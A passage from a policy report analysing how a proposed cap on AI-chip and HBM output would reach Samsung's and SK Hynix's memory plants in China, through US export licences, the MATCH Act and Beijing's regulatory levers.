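Wuxi is the oldest of the three sites and matters most for an output cap. SK Hynix's filing lists two DRAM plants there, C2 (started up in 2006) and C2F (2019), without their wafer capacities. AMRO estimates that Wuxi makes roughly 35% to 40% of the company's DRAM output. The upgrades reported in August and October 2026 were all for NAND, so Wuxi seems to have had no comparable programme.

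The Korean plants in China received new investment in 2025. 观察者网 reports 581.1 billion won for SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, 440.6 billion for its plant in Dalian and 465.4 billion for Samsung's in Xi'an. These sums are small for chip plants. SK Hynix's filing shows that it spent 27.5 trillion won on property, plant and equipment that year. If the two sources count investment in the same way, Wuxi and Dalian together received less than 4% of that total. Yet they make more than a third of the company's memory, and nearly a quarter of its employees work in China. SK Hynix is keeping its Chinese plants competitive while putting most of its new money into Korea.

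### Why estimates of the plants' shares differ

Published estimates of the share of its chips that each company makes in China vary. For Samsung's NAND, AMRO gives 30% to 40%, TrendForce 30% to 35%, and Reuters' sources about 40%. For SK Hynix's NAND, AMRO gives 35% to 37% and TrendForce 40% to 45%. Guancha (观察者网) gives 30% to 40% for both SK Hynix's DRAM capacity and its NAND capacity. AMRO attributes its figures to unnamed industry reports.

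Much of the spread could come from the sources counting different things. Suppose Dalian starts 40% of SK Hynix's NAND wafers, and that its wafers carry 192 layers while the Korean ones carry 238. If each layer held the same amount of data, Dalian would make about 35% of the bits. But Solidigm specialises in cells that store four bits each, and many of SK Hynix's other products use cells that store three. If all of Dalian's cells held four bits and all of the Korean cells three, Dalian's share of the bits would rise to about 42%. Differences in the sources' dates could widen the spread further.

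For an output cap, Wuxi's share matters most, and there the estimates are closer together.

### Whether the plants make any HBM

Samsung makes only NAND at Xi'an, so its HBM must come from elsewhere. It is less clear whether SK Hynix makes HBM at Wuxi, because the company's list of plants puts every DRAM plant under the single heading "DRAM", which would include HBM.

Of the four major construction projects the filing lists, three are in Korea and one is in the American state of Indiana. A new plant in the Korean city of Cheongju, M15X, began processing wafers in early 2026 and is meant for HBM and other next-generation DRAM. In August the company approved another DRAM plant, at Yongin near Seoul, for 35.2 trillion won. It will mainly make HBM and similar products, according to 快科技's *SK海力士砸54万亿韩元新建两座晶圆厂* (2026), and its first cleanroom should open in 2029.

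Ordinary DRAM from Wuxi also can't be turned into HBM once the chips are finished. The DRAM chips in an HBM stack have different circuits and have holes for the vertical wires, and the manufacturer makes those holes while the chips are still part of a wafer. To contribute to HBM directly, Wuxi would need tools for making the holes, or SK Hynix would have to ship partly processed wafers to Korea. Both are possible, but no published account describes either.

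Lithography is another obstacle. DRAM makers print the finest layers of their newest chips with ASML's EUV machines. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to send one to China, and the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has not allowed it. The restriction covers every plant in China, including Korean-owned ones. SK Hynix uses EUV for the DRAM in its current HBM, so its Wuxi plant could not make those chips from start to finish.

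A plant without EUV can still make some kinds of HBM. Micron made the DRAM for its HBM3E without EUV, and SK Hynix did the same for earlier generations of HBM. The stronger reason to doubt that Wuxi makes any HBM is commercial. HBM customers put suppliers through long testing and approval, and SK Hynix has concentrated its HBM investment in Korea. It would be odd for the company to move some of that work to a plant that needs American permission every year for its tools.

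The packaging plants in China make little difference. SK Hynix's plant at Chongqing packages and tests NAND, according to the company's description, cited in 半导体行业观察's *SK海力士重庆工厂，传将有变动*. SK Hynix is considering selling a stake in the plant, in a deal that could value it at about $3 billion, but says it has decided nothing, according to 第一财经's *SK海力士回应“考虑出售重庆工厂”传闻* (2026). SK Hynix also owns 45% of a packaging joint venture in Wuxi, which it paid 789 billion won for services in 2025. Samsung packages and tests chips at Suzhou, west of Shanghai. Inspectors enforcing an HBM cap would want to look inside the Wuxi and Suzhou packaging plants, since stacking is a packaging step, but there is no public sign that either stacks HBM.

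### Each form of cap, plant by plant

The table takes the forms of cap in turn. It assumes that Wuxi makes no DRAM for HBM.

| Form of cap | Xi'an (NAND) | Wuxi (DRAM) | Dalian (NAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new AI chips | No | No | No |
| Ceiling on finished AI chips | No | No | No |
| Ceiling on HBM | No | No | No |
| Ceiling on DRAM wafer starts | No | Yes | No |
| Ceiling on leading-edge logic wafers | No | No | No |
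| Freeze on new plants | Only if it covers empty space in existing plants | Only if it covers extensions | Perhaps, at the second plant |
| Freeze on chipmaking tools | Yes, for upgrades | Yes, for upgrades | Yes, for upgrades |

The "No" entries cover only what the rule would count, so the plants could still lose business. If a cap meant fewer AI servers, data centres would buy fewer drives, and Samsung is refitting its Xi'an plant to supply that market. That loss would come mostly from selling to the AI industry, though, and Samsung would face it wherever it made the drives.

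Some of these entries could change if AI chips come to use high-bandwidth flash, a stack of NAND chips built on the same idea as HBM. SK Hynix and the American company Sandisk are promoting it, and Sandisk planned to send customers its first samples by the end of 2026. A treaty that capped "memory for AI chips" without naming DRAM could then cover these stacks as well, and the plants in Xi'an and Dalian might fall under it, depending on where the firms made the NAND for them.

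The effect of a ceiling on DRAM wafer starts would depend largely on whether the agreement counts wafers by territory or by owner. If it counts by territory, Wuxi would come under China's allowance, and Beijing could decide how to divide that allowance between SK Hynix and CXMT. If it counts by owner, Wuxi would come under SK Hynix's allowance, and the company could choose between cutting there and cutting in Korea. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no DRAM ceiling, but its reliance on each member's own jurisdiction suggests counting by territory. Seoul would have good reason to ask for counting by owner, because counting by territory would let Beijing set the output of a plant that makes more than a third of SK Hynix's DRAM.

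Both NAND sites show how hard it would be to freeze new plants while sparing existing ones. Samsung has empty cleanroom space in X2, and SK Hynix is still equipping its second plant at Dalian. A rule against starting new buildings would allow both projects, while a rule against starting new production lines might stop them. Under the looser rule, the Chinese sites could become more valuable. A new plant takes three to five years to build, whereas refitting existing lines can add output within one, according to Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026). *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper making a case for investment in China, but refitting is still faster than building.

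A freeze on tools would have the largest effect on the three plants. They could keep making their current products if the freeze allowed spare parts and replacements, but they could not move to newer ones. Samsung expects the equipment for its electroplating line around February 2027 and plans to add etching tools in the second half of that year, so a freeze at the start of 2027 would probably leave Xi'an far short of 50,000 V9 wafers a month. Exempting NAND would be difficult because NAND and DRAM plants use many of the same kinds of machine. SK Hynix describes the two manufacturing processes as substantially similar, except that NAND skips one major step. The drafters would have to exempt machines according to which plant they were going to, and then check that the machines stayed there.

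Washington could not enforce a freeze on chipmaking tools in China by itself, either. The site that carried 赵's report also reported in August that both Korean firms were testing Chinese tools at their plants in China, in case the United States tightened its controls. Unless China joined the freeze, the plants could use those tools to get around part of it. The freeze would also delay much larger projects in Korea. In August 2026, SK Hynix approved 54 trillion won for two new plants there, more than fifty times what it invested in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025. If Seoul fought the freeze, it would probably do so mainly to protect the plants at home.

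### How ordinary DRAM from Wuxi supports HBM made in Korea

The Wuxi plant helps SK Hynix make HBM even if none of its chips go into AI chips. The company runs its plants at full capacity, so each wafer of ordinary DRAM it makes in Wuxi frees capacity for a wafer of HBM in Korea.

To see how large this effect could be, take 100 DRAM wafers as SK Hynix's total and put 36 of them at Wuxi, in line with AMRO's range. That leaves 64 in Korea. Suppose that 20 of those are HBM and 44 are ordinary DRAM. The HBM figure is made up for the example. If Wuxi closed, SK Hynix could respond in several ways:

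- It could protect HBM. HBM would stay at 20 wafers, and ordinary DRAM would fall from 80 wafers to 44.
- It could cut both in the same proportion. HBM would fall to about 13 wafers and ordinary DRAM to about 51.
- It could protect ordinary DRAM. It would then have to give up HBM altogether and would still be 16 wafers short.

So Wuxi's output could be supporting all of SK Hynix's HBM production or none of it, depending on which customers' orders the company would cut first if it lost that output. AI companies pay well for HBM, which suggests SK Hynix would cut orders for ordinary DRAM first. But its shift of some HBM4 capacity to ordinary DRAM in 2026 makes it plausible that it would cut HBM instead.

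If Wuxi let SK Hynix switch 10,000 Korean wafers a month to HBM, the extra memory would be enough for roughly 450,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors a year, well above the 260,000 that Nvidia has promised South Korea. This assumes that a DRAM chip for HBM takes up about 120 square millimetres, so that a wafer holds around 500 of them, enough for about 40 stacks of twelve. Perhaps 30 of those stacks would work, after allowing for faulty chips and bad joints. Each Blackwell processor uses eight stacks, so one wafer supplies nearly four processors. The total is an upper estimate because it assumes that TSMC could package all the processors and that one wafer from Wuxi fully replaces one from Korea. Wuxi can't use EUV, so its wafers probably hold fewer bits than the newest Korean ones, and some server customers may want chips that it can't make.

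How much this link matters depends on the cap. If the cap limits HBM, the number of Korean wafers Wuxi frees hardly matters, because SK Hynix could not use them to make HBM beyond the limit. The link matters much more if the cap limits each company's total DRAM wafers, wherever they are made. Suppose the limit for SK Hynix were 90 wafers instead of 100. The company could cut all ten from Wuxi, keep its 20 HBM wafers and supply as many AI chips as before. Without a separate HBM limit, the cap could shrink a Korean plant in China and annoy both Beijing and SK Hynix's Chinese customers without slowing AI. Seoul could fairly object to that version, as could anyone who wanted the cap to work.

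### What would settle how far a cap reaches

The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens inside the Wuxi plant. A list of its machines would help a lot, because a plant can't finish DRAM for HBM without tools for making and filling the vertical holes. Washington probably knows part of that list already, since SK Hynix needs its approval for American equipment. Korean customs records could help test the other possibility by showing whether Wuxi sends part-processed wafers to SK Hynix's HBM plants in Korea. Monthly wafer starts at Wuxi, split by product and process generation, would replace the made-up numbers in the example above. SK Hynix has commercial reasons to keep those figures private, but it could give them to an inspectorate in confidence.

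Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for the Xi'an and Dalian upgrades had approval from American officials. Knowing that, and which machines had already arrived, would show how much of each upgrade a freeze could still stop.

How much the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would affect the three Korean plants in China depends on its equipment annex, which has not been written. If the annex lists etching and deposition machines in general, it would cover all three plants. If it lists only EUV machines and the tools for stacking HBM, the plants could carry on much as they do now, since they have no EUV machines and probably don't stack HBM.

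## American licences for the Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix own their plants in China, but they need the US Commerce Department's permission to install most of the important machines there. Since January 2026, the department has given that permission one year at a time. The forecast that Seoul would follow Washington on an output cap relies heavily on this power. How well that forecast holds up depends on what the department could do to the plants and how soon the damage would follow.

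### How American law reaches a plant in China

American export law still applies to goods after they are sold. Samsung may therefore need a licence to move an etching machine built in California from Korea to Xi'an, just as the toolmaker would to ship it there directly. *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the Korean-owned plants need licences to receive controlled items from their parent companies as well as from outside suppliers.

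The law can also cover machines assembled in other countries, either because they contain American parts or through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made with American technology or software. In December 2024 the department extended this rule to many chipmaking tools but exempted countries with similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Very few advanced tools are free of American technology, so Washington could control most of the market if it were willing to anger its allies.

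The controls that matter for memory chips date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules requiring a licence for equipment going to any plant in China that made advanced chips. DRAM counted as advanced at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND at 128 layers or more. (Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines on the chip, so a smaller number means a finer pattern.) The rules also barred Americans from helping such plants without a licence, which matters because toolmakers' own engineers do much of the maintenance.

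These thresholds depend on what a plant makes, regardless of who owns it, and all three Korean sites are now past them. Xi'an and Dalian make NAND of 236 and 192 layers. Wuxi makes 1z and 1a DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025), and both generations are finer than 18 nanometres. The department did plan to consider ownership when deciding licence applications, refusing most for Chinese-owned plants and judging those for foreign-owned plants case by case.

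### From an open-ended waiver to a yearly licence

Within days of the 2022 rules, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year waiver. In October 2023, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, it extended the arrangement by giving their plants validated end-user (VEU) status (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). VEU status lets suppliers ship approved goods to a plant without applying for a licence each time, and the Korean plants' status had no end date.

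Oxford Analytica gives several reasons for Washington's generosity. It did not want the Korean plants to lose ground to Chinese competitors. Seoul had argued that China already had the fairly basic technology needed to make DRAM and NAND. Washington was also rewarding the two firms for investing in the United States, so it has traded the plants' access for investment before.

The Trump administration called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), released on 29 August, removed three Chinese subsidiaries from the VEU list, effective 31 December. One was still listed under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had completed its purchase of Intel's Dalian plant that March. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork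 a year, or about half an hour per application. That estimate excludes time spent waiting for a decision. The law did not require BIS to consult anyone before ending the open-ended authorizations, and it gave four months' notice.

In September 2025 American officials proposed a yearly "site license" to their Korean counterparts, according to TrendForce, presumably to spare both sides a thousand separate applications. On 30 December, a day before VEU status lapsed, Reuters reported that both firms had their licences for 2026.

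### What the 2026 licences allow

The licences are not public. TrendForce reports that companies must file in advance the types and quantities of equipment they will need for the year, and that officials then review the list. This is awkward for a plant, which can't predict which parts will break during the year. The licences cover certain equipment and technology and set limits on quantity, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne.

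Accounts agree that the licences allow upkeep but differ on whether they allow upgrades. In August 2025 the department said it would let the firms operate their existing plants but not expand capacity or upgrade technology. The Korean newspaper Hankyung, cited by TrendForce, reported in December that this policy would continue under the annual licences. Yet both firms were upgrading in 2026. Samsung told Reuters that its move to 286-layer NAND at Xi'an complied with American rules. 凤凰网科技 reported that SK Hynix also had permission to upgrade from 192 to 240 layers at Dalian.

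Several explanations could reconcile these accounts. The firms may have brought in tools during the last four months of VEU status, when they knew it was ending. They may be using machines that American controls don't cover. Or the department may set a ceiling for each plant and tolerate upgrades below it, despite what its public statements suggest. The 240-layer figure is evidence for a ceiling, at least at Dalian.

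Expansion looks harder to license. AsiaOne reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, met executives of SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm in late October 2026. Kessler maintained that the United States did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or extra capacity, but the department had not formally refused Solidigm's request for tools to fill empty space at Dalian. In 2026 the department seems to have allowed upkeep, been open to negotiating upgrades and held off on expansion.

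### The 2027 licences and the bill before Congress

SK Hynix was negotiating a separate 2027 licence for upkeep at Dalian in early November, according to AsiaOne. There was no public news about Xi'an or Wuxi by early December, which is not alarming in itself, since news of the 2026 licences came only a day before they were needed. But the 2027 licences matter more, because Samsung still has equipment for its Xi'an upgrade due that year, and a licence limited to spare parts could leave the project half finished. Expanding Dalian would also require the US Treasury to waive restrictions on outbound investment. Treasury officials told SK Hynix they would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

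Congress may also change the rules. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would bar the sale anywhere in China of chipmaking tools that the country can't make well enough for itself. Allies that make such tools would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which Washington would extend its own controls to their companies. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing was already objecting in July, when the bill and two others first headed for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding the three bills. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. Congress hopes to pass the package before its year-end recess, according to 葉 (2026)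 in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

고 (2026) points out in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that the Senate bill's effect on the Korean plants depends heavily on one exemption. It covers exports to plants that existed when the law passed and are still held by a company based outside China and the other targeted countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June, has nearly the same wording. Without the exemption, the plants would be in serious trouble, because the Senate's list of banned tools includes the immersion lithography machines that print fine patterns and the cryogenic etchers that cut very deep holes in high-layer NAND.

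The wording leaves several gaps:

- SK Hynix is still equipping its second plant at Dalian, so lawyers could argue over whether that plant "existed" when the law passed. A plant built later would get no exemption.
- A plant would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it. That would lower the price a Chinese buyer would pay, and make it more expensive for the Korean firms to leave.
- Both drafts exempt "exports", but mention re-exports and servicing separately. On a strict reading, a machine sent from Korea or a visit from a repair engineer might not qualify. This is probably loose drafting, because the sponsor's own summary, from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), excepts allied-controlled plants from the ban on both sales and servicing.
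- The Senate draft also restricts any plant whose owner has a joint-development or technology-sharing agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools. A simple purchase would probably be safe, but developing a tool together might not be. The House version has no such clause.

The plants would still need annual licences even under a generous exemption, because the Senate draft leaves the department's existing powers unchanged. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no future president could reverse the new controls without Congress. As long as the Korean plants are exempt, the administration can tighten or relax their licences as it likes. If Congress dropped the exemption, a president who wanted Seoul to join a cap would have much less relief to offer in return.

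### How long the plants could last without American tools

A memory plant that gets parts but no new tools keeps making the same chips while its rivals' chips get cheaper. 권 reports that YMTC mostly makes 160- and 232-layer chips, with small amounts of 294-layer chips. If every layer held the same amount of data, a 232-layer wafer would hold about 21% more than a 192-layer wafer from Dalian, and a 294-layer wafer about 53% more. Rivals' actual cost advantage is smaller because extra layers take longer to make, but it grows with each generation the plant misses.

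Samsung and SK Hynix are already losing share of China's NAND market. According to figures from the research firm Omdia, cited by 凤凰网科技, Samsung's share fell from 36% in 2025 to 33.5% in the second quarter of 2026, and SK Hynix's fell from 20% to 17%. YMTC's rose from 28% to 38.5% over the same period. 凤凰网科技 blames American controls for limiting the Korean firms' upgrades, but YMTC was also expanding, so the controls probably explain only part of the shift.

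The Wuxi plant's technology is ageing too. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix planned no major process change there in 2026 and was keeping its two newest DRAM generations, 1b and 1c, for its plants in Korea. Older chips still sell well when memory is scarce, so denying these plants new tools would take years to ruin any of them.

Cutting off parts and servicing would hurt the plants much sooner. Plasma eats away the rings and liners inside an etching chamber, pumps fail, and lithography machines drift out of alignment. A plant can use up its stock of parts and then strip some machines to keep others going, but its output and yield fall as it does so. No good public estimate exists of how long that would take at Xi'an, Wuxi or Dalian. Months seems more likely than weeks or years, but it depends on how many parts the firms have stored, and they have had good reason to stockpile since August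 2025.

YMTC is the closest precedent for a Korean plant losing American support. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of its plant after the October 2022 rules, and Washington put the company on its export blacklist that December. YMTC kept running and has since overtaken Samsung in China. A Korean plant might not cope as well, because YMTC had strong state support and a strong incentive to help Chinese toolmakers improve. But the Korean firms could now buy from the suppliers that YMTC helped to train. The Chinese tools that the Korean firms have been testing cost 20% to 30% less than Western ones, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). American control over the Korean plants will weaken as Chinese tools improve.

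### Whether licences could buy Seoul's consent

At each renewal, Washington could make the licences conditional on South Korea joining a cap. No American official is known to have proposed this, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from how the licences work.

Losing Wuxi would cost SK Hynix far more than a cap that held HBM at its present level. Bernstein and TrendForce figures suggest that the company earned about $7.6 billion from HBM and roughly $48 billion from other DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. If Wuxi brought in a third of the revenue from other DRAM, it was worth about $16 billion a quarter, twice as much as HBM. Samsung has less at stake. Oxford Analytica puts sales from Xi'an at 11.2 trillion won in 2024, or about $8 billion for the whole year, though memory prices have risen a lot since then. Samsung's HBM brought in slightly more than that in a single quarter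 of 2026.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. Closing Wuxi during a memory shortage would raise prices for American buyers, and Samsung says its Xi'an upgrade is partly for American customers. Much of the lost business would go to YMTC and CXMT, two of the companies the MATCH Act is meant to hold back. Oxford Analytica thought in 2025 that Washington would probably not force such large plants to close. Seoul knows all this and might well defy the threat.

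Refusing upgrades is a more believable threat, but it is already more or less American policy, so Seoul would gain nothing by giving in unless Washington offered to allow them. The licences therefore work better as a reward. Washington could offer to guarantee several years of upkeep and permit modernisation in return for Korea's signature. This would be largely compatible with a cap on HBM or AI chips, because better NAND lines at Xi'an and Dalian would not add to the output of either.

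Solidigm's experience suggests that such permission is hard to get. The company planned to invest about $45 billion in two plants in New York, and argued that more output at Dalian would help to pay for them. AsiaOne reports that it met the Commerce Department nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed keen on the investment, but by then the talks were still going on and approval had not come. Leland Miller, who sits on a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would move "without a green light from the White House". A president might value a cap more than two NAND plants, and a White House that badly wanted one could overrule its export-control officials, though the current White House had not yet done so for Solidigm's $45 billion investment. Lee thinks the episode reflects a wider problem, that Washington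 keeps burdening the companies whose cooperation it needs. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* used the episode to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, and would surely do the same if Washington tied licences to a cap.

Seoul would also have to trust the offer. A cap might last for many years, while a licence lasts for one. Washington has already cancelled the firms' open-ended permission, known as VEU status, on four months' notice, so restoring it would not reassure them much. It might help to write the licences into the agreement, so that Korea's obligations would lapse if Washington stopped renewing the licences.

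The threat also weakens as the firms come to need the plants less. Oxford Analytica expected them to move production elsewhere over the long term, and SK Hynix's treatment of Wuxi fits that forecast. But Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both firms are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, which they wouldn't do if they had given up on those plants. SK Hynix would also struggle to replace Wuxi's output quickly, because Wuxi makes more than a third of its DRAM and the company is building its new Korean plants mainly for HBM and other advanced DRAM. American leverage over Wuxi should therefore fade only gradually, unless the memory shortage ends soon and leaves SK Hynix with spare capacity.

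Washington has a much stronger option, because the plants in Korea also depend on American tools. It could require licences for those tools and refuse them for new HBM lines, which would slow the growth of HBM output whether or not Seoul had signed an agreement. But existing lines could keep running until they ran short of parts, and refusing the licences would be an extraordinary way to treat an ally. Even pressure to match American controls on China has provoked the European Union, whose trade commissioner said that allies should settle export controls by negotiation. 葉 reports that the Dutch government called the MATCH Act an unacceptable overreach.

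The licences could probably help Washington win Seoul's support for a cap that Seoul already found tolerable, especially if SK Hynix lobbied for a deal to protect its Wuxi plant. They look too weak to make Seoul accept a cap it strongly opposed.

### What would settle how much the licences are worth

The terms of the 2027 licences would be the best evidence of what Washington can offer or withhold. If they let Samsung finish its upgrade at Xi'an, Washington is willing to bargain over technology and has something to offer. If they cover only parts, Washington has little left to withhold short of shutting the plants down. The final text of the defence bill will show whether the exemption survives and whether it covers servicing and machines sent from Korea.

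The companies have other evidence. Their stocks of spare parts would show how long each plant could run without new ones, and the results of their tests on Chinese tools would show whether those tools could replace American ones. The minutes of the 2025 talks between Seoul and Washington on the site licences may be the most useful record. If American officials asked the Korean government for a change of policy in return for the licences, and got one, there would be a precedent for using licences to win consent to a cap.

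## What Beijing could do to the plants and their supplies

Washington controls which machines can enter the Korean plants in China, but the plants are on Chinese territory, so Beijing can attach conditions to their business, investigate their prices and stop their products leaving the country. It can also withhold Chinese materials from plants in Korea. It has used all of these powers since 2018, though not all of them against Samsung or SK Hynix. Closing a Korean plant during a memory shortage would hurt China badly, so Seoul has more reason to fear smaller penalties, which would hurt China very little.

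### The conditions on SK Hynix's purchase of Dalian

China's Anti-Monopoly Law lets the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) review mergers between foreign companies that sell enough in China, so SK Hynix needed SAMR's approval to buy Intel's NAND business. SAMR approved the purchase in December 2021, with six conditions concerning enterprise solid-state drives, the storage drives in data-centre servers. These drives connect by one of two common standards, PCIe or SATA. According to the translated decision in SMM's *The General Administration of Market Supervision attached restrictive conditions* (2021), SK Hynix and the Intel business together had more than half of Chinese sales of each type in 2020.

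The second condition obliges SK Hynix to keep expanding its output of these drives for five years. The conflict with any agreement to make less is fairly narrow, because the duty covers drives and not AI chips or HBM. A ceiling on DRAM wafers would hardly affect it either, although many enterprise drives contain a little DRAM. A freeze on chipmaking tools could make the duty harder to meet, but SK Hynix could still make more drives for a while by using NAND that would otherwise go into phones.

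The duty's end date is less clear. SK Hynix can apply to have the conditions lifted after five years, but must keep complying until SAMR agrees. TrendForce's *SK hynix’s China eSSD Business Hits Turning Point* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that the restrictions will not lapse automatically in December 2026. But the duty to expand has its own five-year limit, so it probably ends that month whatever SAMR decides about the other conditions. SK Hynix describes this duty more mildly in its US share filing, as an obligation to maintain a reasonable "production level".

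Two other conditions have no time limit of their own. One forbids SK Hynix to agree with its main competitors in China, even tacitly, to restrict prices, output or sales volumes. A private understanding between Samsung and SK Hynix to limit production could breach this condition, and would probably breach the Anti-Monopoly Law as well. The other condition requires SK Hynix to supply Chinese customers fairly and without discrimination. SMM's translation applies this to "all products", while China Justice Observer limits it to "all related sales", presumably meaning sales of the drives. If it does cover all products, SK Hynix could not respond to a DRAM ceiling by cutting off Chinese buyers first.

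A price ceiling is currently the costliest condition for SK Hynix. The company may not charge Chinese customers more for the drives than their average price in the two years before the approval, on the same terms of sale. It expects this to limit its NAND price increases in China throughout 2026, when prices elsewhere are rising fast. SK Hynix will therefore want Beijing to lift the ceiling just as the five years end, and SAMR can take its time deciding. Yonhap's account includes reasons for SAMR to keep the ceiling and reasons to lift it. Chinese data centres benefit from cheap drives, but a price ceiling on a large foreign supplier also squeezes the profits of Chinese drive makers.

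This gives SK Hynix a reason to avoid annoying Beijing while its application is pending, and to ask the Korean government to do the same, but it would not stop Seoul from signing a cap on HBM.

### How Beijing has treated sellers who hold back

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called in Samsung in December 2017. DRAM prices had risen for six quarters, and Chinese phone makers were struggling with the cost. The agency and Samsung signed a memorandum in February 2018, but accounts of it conflict. Samsung promised to increase DRAM output, according to a Reuters report cited in Caixin Global's *Chipmakers Micron, Hynix Confirm Probe by Chinese Regulator* (2018). A Chinese official told Fan and Wang (2018), in *Chip cooperation with Samsung expands*, that the memorandum covered cooperation in chips and AI and had nothing to do with memory prices. Wu (2018),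 in *NDRC and Samsung Are Said to Be Signing MOU*, expected the agreement to slow the price rises and speed up new capacity.

On 31 May 2018 officials from China's new market regulator, SAMR, visited Micron's Beijing sales office, and SK Hynix and Samsung confirmed similar visits. An association of Chinese phone companies told Caixin Global that complaints from Chinese firms had led to the visits. At that stage TrendForce saw an effort to hold down prices and no sign of a formal antitrust case. By November the head of China's anti-monopoly bureau claimed to have "massive evidence" against the three companies, according to Silicon UK's *China Finds ‘Massive Evidence’ Of DRAM Price-Fixing*. Competition Policy International's *China DRAM manufacturers face large fines in price fixing probe* put the possible fines at $800 million to $8 billion, based on sales in China in 2016 and 2017.

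Beijing never announced a fine, and its grievance ended when memory prices fell steeply from late 2018, so the inquiry did not establish whether the companies had colluded. It shows that a government whose manufacturers buy a lot of memory may treat a shortage as something the sellers arranged and ask them to produce more to fix it.

The same suspicion is back in 2026. Some Chinese phone makers have refused Samsung's latest price increase, according to *Chinese phone makers are rejecting Samsung's latest memory price increase* (Farooqui, 2026). The suspicion also extends beyond China. In November, 观察者网 reported that a federal court in California had refused to dismiss a suit by 17 consumers and small businesses against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The plaintiffs point out that all three companies announced their withdrawal from DDR4, the previous generation of ordinary DRAM, between April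 and June 2025, while demand was still strong. The companies attribute the withdrawal to Chinese competition and the normal replacement of old products. They defeated a similar suit over the 2016–2018 price rises, because companies in such a concentrated market can cut output in parallel without any agreement.

An output cap would be an open agreement to produce less, so the companies would need a government order behind it. Chinese regulators might or might not accept such an order as an antitrust defence. Refusing would be a little awkward, since Beijing has made the same argument. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C exporters for fixing prices and volumes, China's commerce ministry told the US courts that Chinese law had required the coordination. An American appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021, largely out of respect for Chinese law.

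Beijing pressed foreign suppliers to sell more during the shortage of 2018, but in the glut of 2023 it restricted purchases from one of them. That May, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that Micron had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. SK hynix's filing describes the ban as a response to American chip policy. Memory was plentiful at the time, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won that year. Chinese customers could easily buy from other suppliers, so the difference from 2018 makes commercial sense, though two cases can't establish a rule.

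### Nexperia and the power to stop exports

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products made in China.

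The ban worked quickly because Nexperia sent about 70% of its chips to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. Beijing began granting exemptions for civilian buyers after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Beijing got much of what it wanted in under two months, although the two halves of Nexperia kept quarrelling over wafers and payments.

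Beijing could apply the same kind of ban to memory from Wuxi, Dalian or Xi'an. This would harm China much less than closing a plant, since the staff could keep working and the chips would stay in a country that is short of them. The harm to the Korean firms would depend on how much of the output normally leaves China. SK Hynix's Chinese sales subsidiaries brought in 24.3% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while its Chinese plants make more than a third of its memory. This suggests that a fair amount goes to customers outside China, although HBM sold in the United States lowers the Chinese share of revenue, and the sales office that books a sale isn't always in the country where the chips go.

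The Korean plants differ from Nexperia, which had a Chinese owner whose property Beijing could say it was defending. A Korean parent could also respond to an export ban by cutting back its support for the plant or the number of wafers it starts there, and American suppliers could stop servicing the plant's machines. The extra memory for Chinese buyers would then not last. Still, Korean officials drafting a reply to a cap proposal would remember that the Dutch government acted against one company on its own territory, and that within weeks carmakers in several countries had trouble getting chips.

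### Chinese materials and the plants in Korea

Export controls on materials are the only Chinese power that can affect the plants in Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM. China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require a licence to export goods with both civilian and military uses. Beijing imposed this requirement on gallium and germanium in 2023, and on seven rare earths in April 2025.

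Korea got 47.5% of its rare earth inputs from China in 2024, according to ITIF. That figure covers the whole country, so it includes magnets for cars as well as chip plant supplies. It may also miss Chinese material that Japanese suppliers process first. SK Hynix buys most of its raw materials, including wafers, from Korea, Japan and the United States, and says it generally has alternatives for the main ones. But a chipmaker that buys nearly everything from friendly countries can still depend on China two or three steps back in the supply chain, among suppliers it may not check.

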